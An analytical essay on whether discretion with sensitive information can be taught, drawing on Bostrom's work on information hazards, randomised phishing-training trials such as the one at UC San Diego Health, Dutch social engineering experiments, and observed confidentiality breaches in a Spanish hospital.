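# Whether discretion with sensitive information can be taught

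## What discretion is and what would count as teaching it

Discretion with sensitive information means sharing it when, and only when, there is good reason to, including in cases no rule covers. Doctors, lawyers, civil servants and scientists whose results could help somebody build a weapon all need it. An employer who wants discreet staff can train them, hire people who are already discreet, or arrange the workplace so that colleagues expect discretion of one another. Training is the familiar choice. Office staff take courses on protecting the organisation's information, researchers take courses on the ethics and rules of their work, and some life scientists take courses on research that others could misuse. It is hard to say whether these courses make anyone more discreet, because a course can succeed in several senses, most of which fall short of teaching discretion.

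### Information hazards

The most worrying kind of sensitive information is usually called an information hazard, or infohazard, a term from philosophy. Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, which also does harm.

Some of these hazards, which Bostrom calls data hazards, come from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide someone with the right background. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which saves an adversary from searching countless ways to do harm for an effective one. Lewis, Millett and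 colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give a real case in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

In the published version of *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases no response, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. He also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Infohazard judgement therefore involves deciding both whether a particular piece of information is hazardous and who, if anyone, should receive it.

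Rules help with both decisions but are not enough. Lewis and colleagues point to the American policy on dual-use research, meaning research done for a good purpose whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. The policy applied only to seven kinds of experiment, and only when they involved an organism on an official list. They observe that it is easy to imagine hazardous work that the policy would not cover. The danger also depends on who learns the information. The same fact can be hazardous if a rogue state learns it but harmless if a would-be terrorist does, because the terrorist lacks the means to use it.

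### The four parts

In a hypothetical case, an AI evaluator, who tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, has found a way to raise a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Over dinner, a friend who does the same job at another laboratory asks whether she has made any progress on that test. Her contract forbids handing over company documents but doesn't cover conversations like this one. The friend may also have a good reason to ask, because if his laboratory hasn't found the same method, its tests will understate what its own models can do.

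Discretion has four parts: knowing the rule, noticing that a situation calls for discretion, judging a case no rule covers, and acting on that judgement under social pressure. In this example, she has to know what her contract forbids and notice, during a pleasant evening, that a friend's question about how work is going is also a question about hazardous information. She then has to judge what he should hear, if anything, and act on that judgement while he waits for an answer.

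The psychologist James Rest divided moral action in a similar way, into sensitivity, reasoning, motivation and implementation. His components match the parts of discretion only loosely, since none of them is specifically about knowing a rule, but researchers have measured them, and the results bear on whether a person who has one part of discretion is likely to have the others. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) used the records of 385 dental students who had taken an ethics curriculum. Correlations between the measures ranged from −0.08 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so competence in one component was at best a modest guide to competence in another.

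Those figures probably understate the links somewhat. Raters disagreed so much over the sensitivity test that the researchers had 120 randomly chosen portfolios scored again, and scores in professional schools tend to fall within a narrow range. Inconsistent scoring and a narrow range both lower correlations. Still, a person who can recite the rules may not notice when they apply.

### Two ways to fail

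Over-sharing means disclosing information that should be withheld, and over-withholding is the opposite error. Security people worry mostly about over-sharing, and they reasonably argue that nobody can take a disclosure back. As *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* puts it, "it takes just one well-meaning scientist" to release a technological hazard permanently.

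A simple model shows how little carelessness a harmful disclosure requires. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who can each take some step, such as publishing a discovery. All of them want only the common good, and each estimates the step's value with an independent random error. Suppose the true value is −1, meaning the step would do harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone will wrongly think the step worthwhile about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about half. With ten, it is over 80 percent.

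Good judgement in such a group includes allowing for how many others hold the same secret. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. The same mathematics shows the opposite problem when any one person can block a step, because the most pessimistic member then decides and too many beneficial steps are blocked.

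Withholding too much information can harm people, or at least put them at risk. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. They asked to publish without releasing the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, the decision looked responsible but may have increased the risk by sharply limiting the number of groups able to work on a treatment. Secrecy also made it harder to check the finding used to justify it. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

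Official guidance for English health care addresses both sharing too much and sharing too little. *The Caldicott Principles* (2020) restrict confidential patient information to those who need to know it, but also state that the duty to share information for a patient's care is as important as the duty to protect confidentiality. They advise staff facing a novel or difficult judgement to involve a Caldicott Guardian, a person responsible for how the organisation handles such information.

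The two errors need not be equally serious. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But a course can make people more cautious without teaching them to tell cases apart.

A course that only makes people share less has not taught discretion. Suppose an employee receives twenty requests for information, ten of which she should answer and ten of which she should refuse. Before the course, she answers eight of the good requests and five of the bad ones, so she handles thirteen correctly. Afterwards, she answers five of the good ones and two of the bad. Leaks have fallen from five to two, which would please a manager who counts only leaks, but she still handles thirteen requests correctly. She refuses more often but is no better at telling which requests to refuse. An employer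 might still want this change if leaks are very harmful.

Psychologists call the ability to tell cases apart discrimination, and a general lean towards one answer response bias. Misinformation researchers have long disagreed about which of the two their training changes. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of online games meant to help players spot fake news. Where the true and false items were comparable, players became more inclined to call everything false and no better at telling the two apart. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that training improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in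 general. The larger analysis deserves weight, although one of its co-authors, Sander van der Linden, helped to introduce this kind of training for online misinformation. Both analyses needed true and false items to separate discrimination from response bias, and a test of discretion likewise needs both requests that people should grant and requests they should refuse.

### What a study can measure

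Researchers can look for the effects of a course at several points, which form a ladder from the easiest to measure to the hardest:

- knowledge: what people can recall or explain
- attitude: how much they say they care
- decision in a test case: what they choose when a researcher describes a situation
- real conduct: what they do when the situation is their own
- conduct months later: what they still do once the course has faded from memory

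Success at one level does not establish success at the next. People can learn a rule and think it silly, or care a great deal and still choose badly. The gap between test cases and real conduct is the most likely to mislead, because a written case leaves out two of the four parts of discretion. The researcher has already noticed that the situation calls for discretion, and the person answering doesn't risk disappointing a friend.

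Even in an experiment, small changes to the task can affect how people perform. Phishing emails trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, people performed differently when they evaluated these emails than when they decided how to respond to them. They behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect the fraud still left them vulnerable. Other research combines separate skills and attitudes in a single measure. Schöni, Roch and colleagues (2025) report greater "proficiency" after phishing training, based on a score that combines detection ability, knowledge and security attitude. A rise in that score could come from any of the three, so researchers need to report each one separately.

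Pappas and Berne, in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development* (2026), cite reviews in which measures of moral judgement explain roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance in moral behaviour, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. They tested their own course on 84 engineering students and found gains in, among other things, confidence about speaking up and performance in scenarios. They write that the study "tests tractability, not transfer". Employers pay for transfer, which is the use of something learned in training in a different, real situation.

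A further problem with studies that measure the same people before and after a course is that people also change for other reasons, such as getting used to the test or hearing about a leak in the news. A control group of similar people who do not take the course shows how much would have changed anyway. It is best to assign people to the two groups at random, so that keen volunteers do not all end up in one.

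Suppose 200 researchers take a test of discretion scored out of 100, and a randomly chosen half then take a course. Both halves average 55 on the first test. On a second test, the course group averages 66 and the control group 60. The control group gained 5 points without the course, so the estimated effect of the course is 6 points, not 11. To compare this with studies that use other tests, researchers divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 12, the effect size, written d, is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the course would outscore about 69 percent of the control group. Ignoring the control group and dividing the full 11-point gain by 12 would give an effect size of about 0.9.

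An effect size means little unless we know whether it measures judgement or conduct. Suppose teaching improves judgement by a d of 0.5, and judgement correlates with conduct at 0.35. Even if the correlation were entirely due to judgement affecting conduct, which is a generous assumption, conduct would improve by only 0.5 × 0.35, a d of a little under 0.2. By the usual rule of thumb, a study needs about 65 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and around 500 in each to detect the smaller one. A small study that finds no change in conduct therefore provides very little evidence about whether the teaching changed it.

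### Skill, trait or norm

On the skill account, people acquire discretion through instruction and practice, much as doctors learn to diagnose. Narvaez (2017) takes this view of ethics in general, treating moral sensitivity and judgement as forms of expertise that teachers can develop in novices. On the trait account, some people are more discreet than others, and this difference persists over time and across situations, so employers do best to assess discretion before hiring. On the norm account, people are discreet because their colleagues are, or because their colleagues expect it of them, whether or not the expectation is written down.

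| Account | Effect of training | The same person in different settings | Differences between workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Decisions and conduct improve, more so with practice and feedback | Discreet in the kinds of case she has practised, less so in unfamiliar ones | Follow differences in staff training and experience |
| Trait | Little lasting change | About as discreet, compared with other people, in every job and at home | Follow differences in whom each workplace hires and keeps |
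| Norm | Little change unless colleagues' expectations change too | Conduct shifts when she changes jobs or teams | Remain even when the staff are alike |

Evidence that seems to favour one account often fits another. A laboratory with few leaks may have strong norms, or it may have hired cautious people. Someone who has been discreet for twenty years may have a discreet character, or may have spent those years in an office that expected discretion. Even an effective training course could work by showing staff what their employer expects, which would support the account based on norms. Studies are more informative when researchers assign training at random, follow people as they move between workplaces, or compare similar people under different expectations.

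More than one of these accounts can also be partly true. If a course adds ten points to everyone's score, the most discreet person is still the most discreet, so discretion can be both a teachable skill and a stable trait. Whether people use the skill may depend on the norms around them. Pappas and Berne borrow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between internal capabilities, which are a person's trained abilities and dispositions, and combined capabilities, which also require outside conditions that let the person use them. An evaluator who has learned how to deflect a question may still answer it if everyone in her field talks freely over dinner.

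The mix may differ from one part of discretion to another. People could plausibly learn a rule in an afternoon, but the courage to disappoint a friend may depend more on temperament, or on knowing that one's colleagues would have done the same.

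## What security awareness training changes

Security awareness training consists of courses for office staff on protecting information and systems. It offers an unusually good test of whether teaching changes conduct, because some large employers have withheld the training from a randomly chosen group of staff and recorded what everyone did afterwards. Most of this evidence concerns phishing, which employers test by sending staff fake phishing emails and counting how many people fall for them.

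### Knowledge improves more than behaviour

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined the results of 69 studies. Overall, training had a positive effect (d = 0.75). The effect was largest on things thought to lead to behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes (d = 1.02), and much smaller on behaviour itself (d = 0.36). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would outscore about 85 percent of untrained people on knowledge and attitudes, but only about 64 percent on behaviour.

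Prümmer and colleagues conclude that there is "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". That wording is too strong for their numbers. The 95 percent interval for the effect on behaviour, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.09 to 0.80. It includes both no effect and what researchers usually call a large one. The studies therefore haven't shown whether training changes behaviour, though the best single estimate is still a modest benefit. The gap between the estimated effects on knowledge and behaviour is also less certain than it looks. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 4 percent of the time.

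Prümmer argues in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, that the gap is too large for established theories of behaviour to explain, even though those theories predict that intentions are easier to change than behaviour. She suspects that trainers use the same methods for very different behaviours. But a weak link between knowledge and behaviour could produce a gap of about this size. Moral judgement predicts moral behaviour with a correlation of about 0.35. If training works only through knowledge and attitudes, and these predict secure behaviour no better than that, a gain of 1.02 would shrink to about 0.36. The exact match is luck, since the 0.35 comes from research on ethics. Still, a course that works only by telling people things should produce roughly this pattern of a large gain in knowledge and a small one in behaviour.

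The studies behind these averages are also of mixed quality. Of the 69 studies, 48 measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, and 33 measured behaviour, sometimes by asking people how they behaved. The estimate of 0.36 comes from the studies of behaviour that compared separate groups. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2023), an earlier review of 142 papers, found that most studies reported positive effects whatever the topic or method. The most common design was to measure the same people before and after training, samples were often small, and many participants were not employees. Large randomised trials in real workplaces therefore deserve more weight than the average.

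### The trial at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, ran such a trial in 2023. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 19,789 employees, who each received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The trial used ten different emails. One about a change to vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent of recipients, while one about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent.

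The hospital tested embedded training, in which an employee who clicks the link in a fake email immediately sees a page of training material. It randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950 people each. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw, depending on their group, general tips, tips about the email they had just fallen for, a question-and-answer exercise using a general example, or a similar exercise about that email. The hospital also randomized the order of the fake emails so that a run of easy-to-spot ones would not be mistaken for learning.

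Averaged across the ten lures, the control group clicked on 13.8 percent of emails and the trained groups on 12.0 percent, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5 percent, with an interval from 5 to about 14 percent. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital assigned the groups at random, so differences between the people in them are also an unlikely explanation. But the quality of the lure affected clicking far more than training did, and no training format was consistently the best.

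Staff received little training, which helps explain the small benefit. They saw the material only if they clicked, and in a typical round only about one in ten did. The rest got no training that month, although many of them would fall for a later email. By the end of the eighth month, 56 percent of staff had clicked at least once. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only about 24 percent of them. Depending on the format, between 37 and 51 percent of sessions lasted no time at all, though software that blocks scripts on web pages may account for some of those. Staff do not seem to have tired of the training over time, since they completed 23 percent of first sessions and 24 percent of later ones.

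The 1.7 points therefore measure the programme's effect across a whole workforce, including people who never saw the material or closed it at once. This is the figure an employer needs when deciding whether to buy the programme, but it is a poor guide to what people would learn from a lesson they completed.

The same staff also had to take a general security course every year, but the evidence on this course is weaker because there was no control group. Ho and colleagues compared people who had taken it recently with people who had taken it months before. The two groups are probably similar, since the due date depends mainly on when someone joined the hospital. Time since the course made almost no difference. The odds of failing a test fell by 0.2 percent for each additional 30 days, whereas they would have risen if the course gave protection that wore off.

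This result is evidence against a benefit that fades over the year. It is consistent with either a useless course or one whose benefit never fades, because in either case recent and earlier trainees would be equally likely to click. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, given how quickly gains have disappeared in other studies, but the hospital's records don't rule it out.

### Did the people who finished learn more?

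Among people at the hospital who received the interactive exercises, those who completed at least one had about 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than those who completed none. If the exercises caused that difference, getting more people to finish them might reduce failures.

But the hospital did not randomly assign who finished the training. People who answer every question in a security exercise on a working day may be more careful in general, and would click on fewer phishing links with or without the exercise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that if finishing merely identified careful people, those who finished the plain pages of tips should also have done better afterwards, and they did not.

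The argument has some force, but finishing a page of tips is a much weaker sign of care than finishing an exercise. Staff could finish a page of tips by scrolling to the bottom and pressing a button, while the exercises required an answer to every question. Staff completed only 16 percent of the general exercises, compared with 33 percent of the general pages of tips, and 24 percent of the tailored versions in both formats. Because the exercises were harder to finish, they could select more careful people even if neither format taught anything.

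Completing more interactive sessions did not significantly reduce failures further, and neither did spending more time on them. This slightly weakens the explanation that employees learned from the sessions, though one session may have been enough. Each additional plain page an employee completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of failing. Selection could easily account for this, because employees can complete several sessions only if they fail several tests.

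The randomised comparison between formats cannot settle whether finishing the interactive exercise reduces clicks. Suppose a fifth of people finish it and it cuts their clicks by 19 percent. Even if everyone in the group had been sent the exercise, the group's overall failure rate would fall by less than half a percentage point, which is about as large as the differences the hospital saw between formats. An employer could test the effect by choosing some staff at random, requiring them to finish the exercise, and comparing everyone in that group with everyone in a group left alone.

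### Lessons, reminders and threats

Two field experiments in Switzerland help explain what training does when it works. The longer one, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. The company randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page if they fell for an email, though reading it was voluntary. The half offered training clicked more often, 3,593 times (about 6.1 percent of emails) compared with 3,087 (about 5.2 percent) for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often, 2,730 times compared with 2,155.

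Lain and his co-authors suggest that the page of advice made staff worse by giving them a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 percent of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire, so their explanation is a plausible guess rather than a finding. Lain and his colleagues limit their result to this particular way of delivering voluntary training.

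The company also tested warnings placed at the top of the fake emails. Staff who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. The three groups were about the same size, so a one-sentence warning cut clicks by nearly two thirds. The real benefit may be smaller, because the company put warnings only on its own fake emails and staff could have learned that a warning meant a test. Even so, the warnings reduced clicks far more than the training did.

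The shorter experiment separated the content of training from the experience of being caught. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees in nine randomly assigned groups. Some groups saw a training page immediately after entering their login details on the fake site. Others received what the researchers call a deterrent, an email the next morning from the IT department warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The employee's manager received a copy. The control group never found out that they had failed. Among people who failed at least one test, the results were:

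| Group | Clicked on two emails | Clicked on all three | Entered login details twice | Entered login details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page only | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Deterrent email only | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 31.5% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The deterrent email contained no advice on recognising phishing, yet it did at least as well as the training page. People who received only the deterrent clicked less than people who received only the training, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they entered their login details. Adding training to the deterrent made no significant difference. Each group had only 127 to 151 people, so a modest benefit from the training content could have gone undetected.

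Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, suggest why the content mattered so little. Almost all said they had not gone through it. The few who had read it felt they already knew it, and one could list the usual signs of a phishing email despite having fallen for every fake in the study. They blamed the volume of email and work pressure. Many valued the tests as a periodic reminder to be careful. Lain and colleagues conclude that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge, and that training works mainly by reminding people that the threat exists.

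The results fit that conclusion but do not quite establish it, because no group received a plain reminder. The deterrent was also a threat that an employee's manager could read. It may have worked by bringing phishing to mind, by making people want to avoid a tedious course, or by showing them that their manager cared. If the manager's concern mattered most, the result would support the view that people behave well when others expect it of them. Promising employees a box of chocolates for reporting phishing had no detectable effect on either reporting or failures.

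### How quickly the gains fade

The benefits of phishing training wear off, as those of a reminder would. Ho and colleagues review studies in which people did better on security quizzes immediately after training, but four to five months later did no better than before it. In another study they cite, the gains from a single session had disappeared after one month. Lain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people retain the benefit of a phishing exercise for about 10 to 30 days. They suspect that people become less alert, since those they interviewed still remembered what a phishing email looks like.

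The time between emails may partly explain why the trials' results differ. In the six-week experiment, where training helped, the emails arrived at least two weeks apart. In the 15-month experiment, where it did not, the gap averaged nearly two months, so any extra alertness could have faded before the next email came. UC San Diego Health's emails were monthly, and the benefit there was also between those in the other two trials. However, these are only three trials, they differed in many other ways, and fading could explain why training didn't help in the longest one but not why it did harm.

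If alertness is what fades, continuous training might keep it up, and Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* that it does. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies, all subsidiaries of one holding company, through 12 months of fake emails. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of fake emails that fooled employees dropped from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year.

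However, everyone in this study was subject to the training. The researchers divided staff into 30 random groups only to spread out the emails, so that colleagues could not warn one another. Without an untrained group, we can't tell how much of the fall came from training and how much from the choice of emails. Nobody received the same email twice, and the success rates of the 31 emails ranged from zero to 36 percent. A few weaker emails towards the end of the year could have produced much of the improvement.

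Tóth and colleagues also write that employees who received feedback after a failure were 70 percent less likely to repeat it. That figure is actually the share of people who failed once and did not fail again, and most of them might not have failed again anyway. Across the whole study, employees fell for 5.1 percent of the emails. If someone who has just failed learns nothing and has a 5.1 percent chance of falling for each of five more emails, the chance that she falls for none of them is 0.949⁵, or about 77 percent. Some people are more susceptible than others, so the real figure without training would be lower, but 70 percent is not by itself evidence of learning. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, attribute most repeat clicking at an American university to lasting differences between employees.

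*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that researchers report phishing exercises to the same standard as clinical trials, with a diagram showing how many people they assigned to each group, trained, followed up and analysed. Such a diagram would have made the missing control group obvious.

### Is this evidence about discretion?

Being discreet differs from spotting a deceptive email. In a phishing test, the sender is lying about who they are, and the right response is always to refuse. The AI evaluator at dinner is talking to an honest friend who may deserve an answer, and refusing him is awkward, unlike ignoring an email.

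A phishing test contains only fakes, so an employee who ignored every email would get a perfect score, and a fall in failures may reflect only wariness. Wariness does produce mistakes. In the 15-month Swiss experiment, staff reported 7,191 suspicious emails that were not part of the exercise, and 3,531 of them were harmless. Reporting a harmless email does little harm, but refusing information to a colleague who needs it may do much more.

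Security quizzes measure one of the four parts of discretion, knowing the rule, and this is where training has its largest effect. The field trials mostly measure noticing that a situation calls for care. They do this well because employees are busy with their own work and aren't told they are being tested. The trials measure acting under social pressure only weakly, since an urgent email from a fictitious department is easier to resist than a person waiting for an answer. They don't measure judgement in cases no rule covers, because a rule covers every case they include. Experiments in which a caller or visitor asks for confidential information are closer to the dinner conversation.

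Clicks are a rough measure even of over-sharing, because someone who clicks on a link has not yet disclosed anything. The choice of measure can also affect whether training appears to work. In the six-week experiment, the training page did not significantly reduce clicks, but it did reduce how often people entered their login details.

The objection is right about judgement but goes too far if it dismisses the evidence altogether. The Swiss employees knew the signs of phishing but didn't think of them while clearing their inboxes. An evaluator could likewise answer her friend's question before she realises that the answer is sensitive. A course that taught her only the rules would not do much to prevent that.

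It is less clear whether the poor results for phishing should make us pessimistic about teaching discretion. Phishing is arguably the easy case, because it has a clear right answer and staff practise on realistic examples and get feedback within seconds. If training achieves so little there, it should arguably achieve even less where the right answer is disputed and people may never learn that they made a mistake.

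But resisting phishing is also hard in ways that discretion often isn't. Attackers design their emails to get past whatever staff have learned, whereas most people who ask about a colleague's work are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of the failure at UC San Diego Health also came from staff not receiving any training, since most people closed the page within 10 seconds. A laboratory with thirty researchers could train them all in person for an afternoon, which might well teach them more. The effect would still fade. Office workers meet suspicious emails all the time, but a researcher may go a year without anyone asking her for something hazardous, and by then she has probably lost whatever alertness she took from the afternoon.

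## What people do when they can disclose or look up confidential information

Employees never meet the person making the request in a phishing test, but in a few other field experiments, researchers have visited staff, phoned them or stopped them in the street to ask for information they probably should have kept private. Other researchers have followed hospital staff at work and noted what they let slip, or used computer records to see who opens patients' files without a reason. Most of these studies are small or have other serious weaknesses.

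### Handing over the office key

Social engineering is the manipulation of people into helping with an attack, often through a plausible request. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees of a Dutch university to ask, following a script, for the office key. The researchers had told a randomly chosen half of the employees about the dangers of social engineering, how to recognise it and what to do about it.

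Among staff who had received no warning, 62.5 percent gave up their keys, compared with 37.0 percent of those who had been warned. The difference is 25.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 43 points, based on about 59 people in each group. The warning therefore probably helped, but the effect could be small or very large. Half of the visitors also claimed some authority, which made no significant difference.

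People may have complied partly because the visitors seemed helpful. In a similar experiment, reported in *Physical Location of Smart Key Activators*, each visitor described a problem, offered a solution and then asked for the employee's electronic key. The visitor offered to take the key to the device that activates it, which would save the employee the walk, so refusing meant turning down a favour in person. Of 116 employees, 58.6 percent handed over their keys.

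Bullée, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands in which only 3 percent said they would hand their office key to a stranger. In his experiments, 59 percent of staff who had not been warned handed theirs over. The University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) describes the enlarged sample of 162 people behind that figure, which is slightly lower than the 62.5 percent in the original experiment. Some employees gave the stranger a whole set of keys, including those to their home and car, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

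The gap between 3 and 59 percent is an unreliable measure of self-deception. Bullée does not report comparing each person's prediction with that person's behavior. The survey also asked about "a stranger", so respondents already knew that the visitor was suspect, whereas the employees met someone with a reasonable story. Written test cases give similar hints, so if a course evaluation asks people what they would do, nearly everyone may answer correctly before the course begins. The evaluation would then show little about whom the course helped.

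Bullée attributes part of the gap to optimism. People think that an attacker is unlikely to choose them and that they would resist better than others, so they conclude that other people need the training. An employer therefore shouldn't rely much on staff to say whether they need training in discretion.

### How long a warning lasts

Bullée and other researchers at Twente also tested a warning against a telephone scam. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), four students phoned 48 scientific staff and said that the employee's computer was sending out spam. The caller added that there was nothing to be ashamed of, claimed to have already helped three people that morning, and said the problem would take two or three minutes to fix. The caller then asked the employee to download a program from an unfamiliar website and run it.

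Some staff had received a leaflet explaining how scammers operate and how to detect and respond to them, along with a card holder printed with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Twelve of the 26 people the researchers counted as unwarned complied (46 percent), compared with one of the 11 warned a week earlier (9 percent) and six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier (55 percent).

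These results suggest that the warning worked for a week and had worn off completely by the following week, but too few people were tested to establish this. If three more people in the one-week group had run the program, its rate would have been 36 percent. Bullée and colleagues used a chi-square test, which is unreliable with so few people. They reported probabilities of about 3 and 2 percent that chance alone would produce differences as large as those between the one-week group and the other two. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 6 percent for both.

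Even that is too favourable, because the researchers assigned whole departments to receive the warning. People in the same department share habits and sometimes tell each other about strange phone calls, so 11 people from a few departments provide less information than 11 people chosen separately. The staff came from only nine research groups.

The researchers also counted people as unwarned if they could not remember the leaflet or card holder. This probably made the warning look more effective than it was, since people who forget a warning are unlikely to be those it helped most. Bullée and colleagues do not report how many people they reclassified this way. The number could be around ten, because they had sent the warning to about two thirds of the potential participants but counted fewer than half of those they phoned as warned. If five of these people belonged in the one-week group and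 two of the five had complied, that group's compliance rate would be three in 16, or 19 percent instead of 9.

Because of the same decision, everyone left in the two-week group remembered the warning, yet six of the 11 ran the program anyway. If the effect did fade, it wasn't because they forgot that the warning existed. Alertness may fade before knowledge does, as with phishing training.

The enlarged sample for the thesis gives a steadier estimate of the overall benefit. Among 92 staff, 40 percent of those who were not warned complied, compared with 17.2 percent of those who were, according to the University of Twente. Bullée concludes in his CREST article that one round of training is not enough, but that repeating the same message is also ineffective and may backfire. He recommends regular training with new material, which these experiments did not test.

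### Warnings that do nothing

Fading cannot easily explain every failure. In *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) asked visitors to the shopping district of a medium-sized Dutch town for their email address, nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number and, if they shopped online, what they had bought and where. Some visitors first answered questions intended to bring online crime to mind, and some were warned not to disclose personal information.

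Neither measure reduced disclosure, and there were signs that the warning increased it. Overall, 79.1 percent gave an email address and 43.5 percent gave the bank digits. Among online shoppers, about nine in ten named the product and the shop. The warning presumably came during the same encounter, so its effect had little time to fade.

The contrast with the office keys could have several causes. Shoppers were entitled to disclose their own information, and some may have sensibly decided to give a survey their email address. An employee who gives away the key to a university office risks something that belongs to others. The warnings also differed. The Twente leaflet described a particular trick and how staff should respond, while a general warning against disclosing personal information leaves people to work out whether a given request is dangerous.

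Bullée and Junger (2020), in *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, combined 37 effect sizes from 19 experiments with 23,146 participants. Some interventions against social engineering were highly effective and others had no effect. Intensive interventions worked better than light ones, and narrow ones worked better than broad ones. The average effect was positive, according to a Dutch version of the same analysis, *Social engineering* (2020). A later student thesis, *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, puts the average at about half a standard deviation, though it deserves less weight as a student thesis.

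The finding about narrow focus fits the difference between the leaflet and the street warning. But it comes from comparing separate experiments, which may also have differed in their participants and in how soon the attack followed. If the finding is right, it is a problem for teaching discretion. A course can concentrate on one trick because the trick has a recognisable form, but discretion includes cases that no rule covers and that a trainer may not have anticipated.

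Like the phishing trials, the Twente experiments included no honest requests, so they cannot show that people became better at telling honest requests from deceptive ones. To test whether the leaflet improved judgement, the researchers would also have had to send honest visitors, such as a caretaker who really needed the key, and count how many of the warned employees turned them away.

### What observers saw in a hospital

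Most indiscretion at work involves no attacker. For *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice* (2016), Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues recruited 99 medical students (two dropped out) to record breaches of confidentiality during placements at a large Spanish university hospital. Over four academic years, the students logged 33,157 hours and recorded 520 breaches, which the researchers report as one per 62.5 hours.

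Looking up patient information or disclosing it to people not involved in the patient's care accounted for 54.6 percent of the breaches. Staff discussed identifiable patients in lifts, on stairs and in front of other patients. At the door of an examination room, one physician told a drug company's representative about a psychiatric patient. Another 34.4 percent involved the care of records, such as files left on trolleys in corridors. The researchers attributed the remaining 11 percent to the hospital's premises, equipment or organisation. Surgeons, for example, often had to talk to families in a corridor about an operation because there was no suitable room.

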